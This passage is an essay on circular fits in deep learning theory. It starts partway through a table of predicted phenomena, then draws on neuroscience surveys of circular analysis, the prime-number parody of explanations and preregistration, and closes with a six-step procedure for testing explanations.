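|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent from model complexity | Number of examples a network can fit | Training error of trained networks | Test error | Peak moved as expected; height and width not predicted |
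| Grokking delay from weight norm | Norm at which networks generalise, and how fast the norm shrinks | Calibration on ten runs | 26 runs at other settings | Average error of 17.7%, or roughly 20% without the norm |
| Grokking from competing circuits | Critical dataset size | Test accuracy | Effects of removing data and changing weight decay | Networks stopped generalising as predicted; size not predicted |
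| Scaling exponent from data dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Final layer of GPT-2 | Loss curve | At least 90 dimensions measured, 53 needed |
| Scaling exponent from skill frequencies | Power for skill use | Gradients of the smallest Pythia model | Losses of larger models | 1.24 measured (error of 0.2 or more), 1.083 needed |
| Scaling exponent from text statistics | Decay rates β and γ | β from raw text, γ from trained models | Loss against amount of text | TinyStories: 0.185 predicted, 0.173–0.185 measured |
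| Emergence from a loss threshold | Loss of about 2.2 | Performance curves | Nothing | Same threshold for four tasks and three model sizes |
| Forecasts from fitted curves | Constants of the loss curve | Calibration on smaller models | Larger models | Very close for GPT-4; off by 0.149 on average for Delphi |

If each prediction is classified by its least independent input, two of the eight key quantities come from the outcome itself (the critical dataset size and the loss threshold), two from calibration and four from trained networks. None comes entirely from the raw data or an untrained network, and none comes from derivation or experimental design. The text statistics come closest to relying only on raw data, because anyone can compute β from the text alone, but γ requires trained models.

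The sources avoid circular fits much better in simplified settings. Theorists derived the location of the double descent peak in least squares, and experimenters have held the weight norm fixed, chosen the number of inputs to a teacher network and set the frequencies of artificial skills. Researchers in this area therefore know how to avoid the problem. But the strongest methods are hardest to use on natural language, where the answer matters most, because nobody can set the dimension of English or list the skills it requires.

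Two of the eight cases have circular fits, and in both the circularity affects only part of the theory. This proportion doesn't estimate how common circular fits are, because the eight are hand-picked, well-known cases with enough published numbers to check.

### Two surveys from neuroscience

Nobody seems to have published a count of circular fits in deep learning theory. The closest is Li and colleagues' survey of 51 scaling-law papers, which recorded whether researchers described their fits and shared their code, but not whether the fits were circular. The best figures on how common circularity is come from neuroscience.

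*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) looked at studies that use functional MRI, which typically measures activity at around 100,000 small locations in the brain, called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond most strongly to something and analyse only those. Using the same data for both steps can bias the result, because some voxels are selected for noise that happens to favour the hypothesis.

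Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis was circular. Another 20 didn't describe their methods well enough to tell, so the share could be as high as 57%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all of these papers were wrong in their main claims, since a claim may not depend on the circular analysis and the bias may be small. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and results that look better are easier to publish.

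Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the bias can be. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a simple classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier seemed to identify which judgement a person was making more than 90% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but random numbers gave equally good results. When the researchers selected the voxels without using the test scans, accuracy for the judgement fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The first analysis therefore couldn't distinguish the real effect of object type from the spurious effect of judgement.

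The split into halves didn't help because the selection had already used both halves. The same thing can happen in deep learning if somebody tries several layers, dimension estimators or fitting ranges on all the available runs, picks the best, and then reports its error on "held-out" runs. Those runs influenced the choice of method, even though they weren't used to set the constants.

Milder selection can also cause false alarms. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, but not to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested for a difference between A and B. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in 20 of 100 simulations, even though the selection had correctly found the active region.

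### Known facts presented as discoveries

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, counted a different fault, in which a result is real and reproducible but repackages what researchers already knew. This happens when a study compares a new idea with a weak alternative that leaves out the known facts.

Rubinov's example is an artificial brain network with a "controllable core", a group of regions whose activity takes little stimulation to induce. The core adds nothing detectable beyond the network's clusters, which neuroscientists already knew about. The network scores 3.02 on a measure of the core, and random networks that include the clusters average 3.00 (95% interval 2.87 to 3.12). The core would look like a discovery if the network were compared only with random networks that have the same number of connections at each node, which average 2.72 (2.62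 to 2.88).

Rubinov evaluated 235 papers from ten journals. 61% used a network model of the relevant kind, and 56% of those (95% interval 48% to 64%) had at least one circular analysis, which is about a third of all the papers. Applying these rates to 11,395 articles from 2013 to 2022 gives more than 3,000 affected studies. Rubinov calls this extrapolation rough, and it assumes that ten prominent journals are typical of the rest. The 56% applies only to papers with a network model, so The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, overstated the share when it reported that the errors may affect more than half of the papers in the field.

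Neither survey gives a rate for deep learning, where the data are different and experiments are far easier to repeat, but the distinction between the two faults still applies. New data will usually expose a result that came from fitting noise. They won't expose a redundant result, because the known facts also hold in the new data. The weight-norm law, for example, did well on new runs, but a rule without the norm did nearly as well. An explanation therefore needs to be compared with a simple baseline as well as tested on held-out data.

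### A theory about prime numbers

A measurement can be made without using the outcome and still explain nothing. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar rounded every parameter in a network to a whole number and counted the primes. Averaged over ten random seeds, the count tracked test performance in a double descent experiment and a grokking experiment. The count doesn't use the test labels, so it isn't a circular fit in the ordinary sense.

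The prime count works because it depends on the size of the parameters. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small parameters has few primes. In the grokking experiment, most parameters start close to zero and grow only when test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more parameters to count.

An intervention would show that the theory is wrong. If we took a network with ReLU activations, multiplied one layer's weights and biases by ten, and divided the next layer's weights by ten, the network would give the same answers but the number of primes would change. The weight norm would change too, so the same objection applies to it. But experimenters have held the norm at different levels and seen the grokking delay change, whereas nobody expects a penalty on prime numbers to improve a network.

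Jeffares and van der Schaar use the parody to distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses from broad explanatory theories. A narrow hypothesis explains one puzzle after the fact and has no reliable implications elsewhere, whereas a broad theory concerns a general principle that a puzzle can be used to test. Double descent, for instance, was interesting because it seemed to contradict the bias-variance tradeoff, the principle behind the U-shaped error curve that practitioners use when deciding how large a model should be.

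They also point out that every network already has a perfect but useless explanation. Anyone can calculate each activation and parameter update exactly, which predicts everything the network does but gives us no general principle. Since accuracy alone is not enough, they judge explanations by practical usefulness, and acknowledge that this judgment is partly subjective.

Whether an explanation is circular is a separate question from how broad it is. The prime count is narrow but uses an independent measurement, while a broad theory may well contain a constant fitted to the outcome. A circular fit is easier to detect in a broad theory, because the same constant has to work in more than one place.

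### Recording predictions in advance

Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. They mention it only briefly, in a list of good practices that also includes reporting negative results and repeating other people's experiments. The case for preregistration is stronger than this suggests, because many of the choices that can make a fit circular don't appear in the final formula. Readers can count the constants in a formula, but they can't tell from it how many layers, cut-offs and fitting ranges its author tried first.

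Truong and colleagues relaxed their definition of grokking for one test after seeing the runs. If they had recorded a plan beforehand, readers could have seen the results under both definitions. OpenAI's registered forecast for GPT-4 and the formulas that Ruan and colleagues published before newer models came out are closer to preregistration.

Small networks take so little compute to train that someone could run the experiment, see the answer and then preregister the "prediction". A prediction is more convincing if another group trains the model, or if the model doesn't exist yet. Preregistration also doesn't make a theory any better. A theory based on prime numbers would be no more sensible if its prediction were recorded in advance, and the prediction might even succeed if parameters keep growing as test accuracy rises.

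### The case for a predictive theory

Jamie Simon and co-authors are more optimistic. Their April 2026 paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argues that such a theory is already forming and proposes the name "learning mechanics". By analogy with physics, the theory would describe how training moves a network's parameters and predict averages and totals rather than each parameter's behaviour.

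They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. To be fundamental, it must ultimately follow from a description of how networks are trained, but it can use assumptions about weights or performance in the meantime. A fitted constant is therefore acceptable as long as somebody eventually derives it. To be predictive, the theory must make claims that simple, repeatable measurements can support. To be humble, its limits must be explicit. This matters for circular fits, because otherwise a defender can decide after each failure that the case was outside the theory's range.

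Their evidence includes solvable models, very wide networks that are easier to analyse, and regularities that appear in many kinds of network. One practical success concerns the learning rate, whose best value normally changes as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best setting stays nearly the same, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the setting on a large one. The engineers are still calibrating a constant, but they have a theoretical reason to expect it to carry over. The theory strictly covers only the limit of very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

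Simon and colleagues call the ability to calculate scaling exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. They acknowledge that no theory reliably passes it in realistic settings, though they cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. Their case is therefore strong for simplified models but unproven for the exponents that engineers care about most.

Their advice on finding new laws also carries a risk. They observe that most summary statistics of a network don't follow a simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity, and they encourage theorists to search for such quantities. Many good laws of physics began this way, but the same kind of search would also find the prime count. A quantity found by searching needs to be tested on networks that weren't part of the search.

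### Five kinds of independent measurement

Training cannot influence statistics computed from the raw data. However, someone may have chosen a statistic because it gave the right answer, and the network may not use the structure it describes. A third factor may also determine both the statistic and the outcome, as the spectrum did in the artificial data of Maloney and colleagues.

An untrained network adds information about the architecture. Before training, one can compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every parameter for each input. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by how well their gradients line up. If the parameters barely move during training, the network behaves like kernel regression with this kernel, and the formulas for kernel error curves predict its test error without using anything the network learns.

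Using the kernel of the untrained network also assumes that the parameters barely move during training. Simon and colleagues trained a small network of 200 hidden units to imitate a teacher network. When they multiplied the small network's output by 30, the weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's weights, so the kernel no longer described the network. Predictions that ignore feature learning tend to overestimate how much data a network needs.

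Separate training runs can measure a quantity that is hard to isolate in the run of interest. For example, the difficulty of memorising can be measured in a run with random labels, where the timing of grokking in the original run can't influence it. It is still unclear whether memorising random labels is a good substitute for memorising the original ones, and whether the difficulty varies too much between seeds to predict anything.

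In an intervention, the experimenter sets the key quantity and observes the outcome. This is the only one of the five that directly tests whether the quantity causes the outcome or only changes alongside a cause. The June experiments on the weight norm did this carefully, because each altered run had the same starting weights, training examples and early history as its unaltered counterpart. But the researchers expressed the norm as a multiple of its value at grokking in runs without the intervention, so the unit still came from the outcome. An intervention may also change other things, and the quantity may have a different effect when it is set than it has in ordinary training.

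An intervention that has little effect can also mislead, if the quantity recovers before it has much time to act. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes an experiment by Rupa on the late stage of training, when an image classifier's features bunch together by class. Rupa changed the size of the features once, to 0.3 or 3 times its natural value. As training continued, the size returned to normal and the timing of the bunching hardly changed, which Rupa took as evidence that the size wasn't a cause. But a single change to the weight norm also had little effect, while holding the norm fixed had a large one.

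Constants derived from the training rule leave the least room for adjustment. One example is the limit on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss around the current parameters. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If η = 0.01 and h = 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends up further away on the other side. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

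In experiments on CIFAR-10 with three architectures and several learning rates η, sharpness rose during training and then stayed at or just above 2/η. The 2 comes from a simple calculation of where instability begins, not from a fit. Later work explains why sharpness stays there instead of the training run breaking down. Why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and how it relates to test performance, are still open questions.

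A derivation also applies only to the training rules it covers, as the weight-norm law's problems with AdamW show. The theorem behind the March version of that law gives the delay only up to a constant factor, so it determines how the delay should change with the settings but not how many steps it lasts.

### A short test procedure

Someone with a new explanation could test it in six steps:

1. Write down the formula, the source of each constant and exactly how to measure the key quantity, including the layer, cut-off and fitting range.
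2. Choose a simple baseline that leaves out the key quantity, and calibrate it on the same runs as the theory.
3. Find settings where the theory and the baseline disagree by much more than the variation between random seeds.
4. Publish both predictions before training, along with the size of error that would count as a failure.
5. Train several networks at each setting and report all of them, including any that never grok or never improve.
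6. Repeat the analysis with a fake outcome. For a grokking delay, this could mean picking a random step in each run and treating it as the moment of grokking. If the theory "predicts" the fake delays equally well, the fit is circular.

One could test the May version of the weight-norm law on two groups of networks, both trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, with squared norms at memorisation of about 5,000 in one group and 20,000 in the other. Different starting weights might produce this gap. With its published constants, the law predicts delays of about 1,400 and 4,100 steps, while the baseline, 3.1/(ηλ), predicts 3,100 steps for both groups. Delays vary by around 20% between repeated runs, so five networks in each group should be enough to distinguish the law from the baseline. The law could well fail, since a single change to the norm at memorisation had little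 effect on the delay in earlier experiments.
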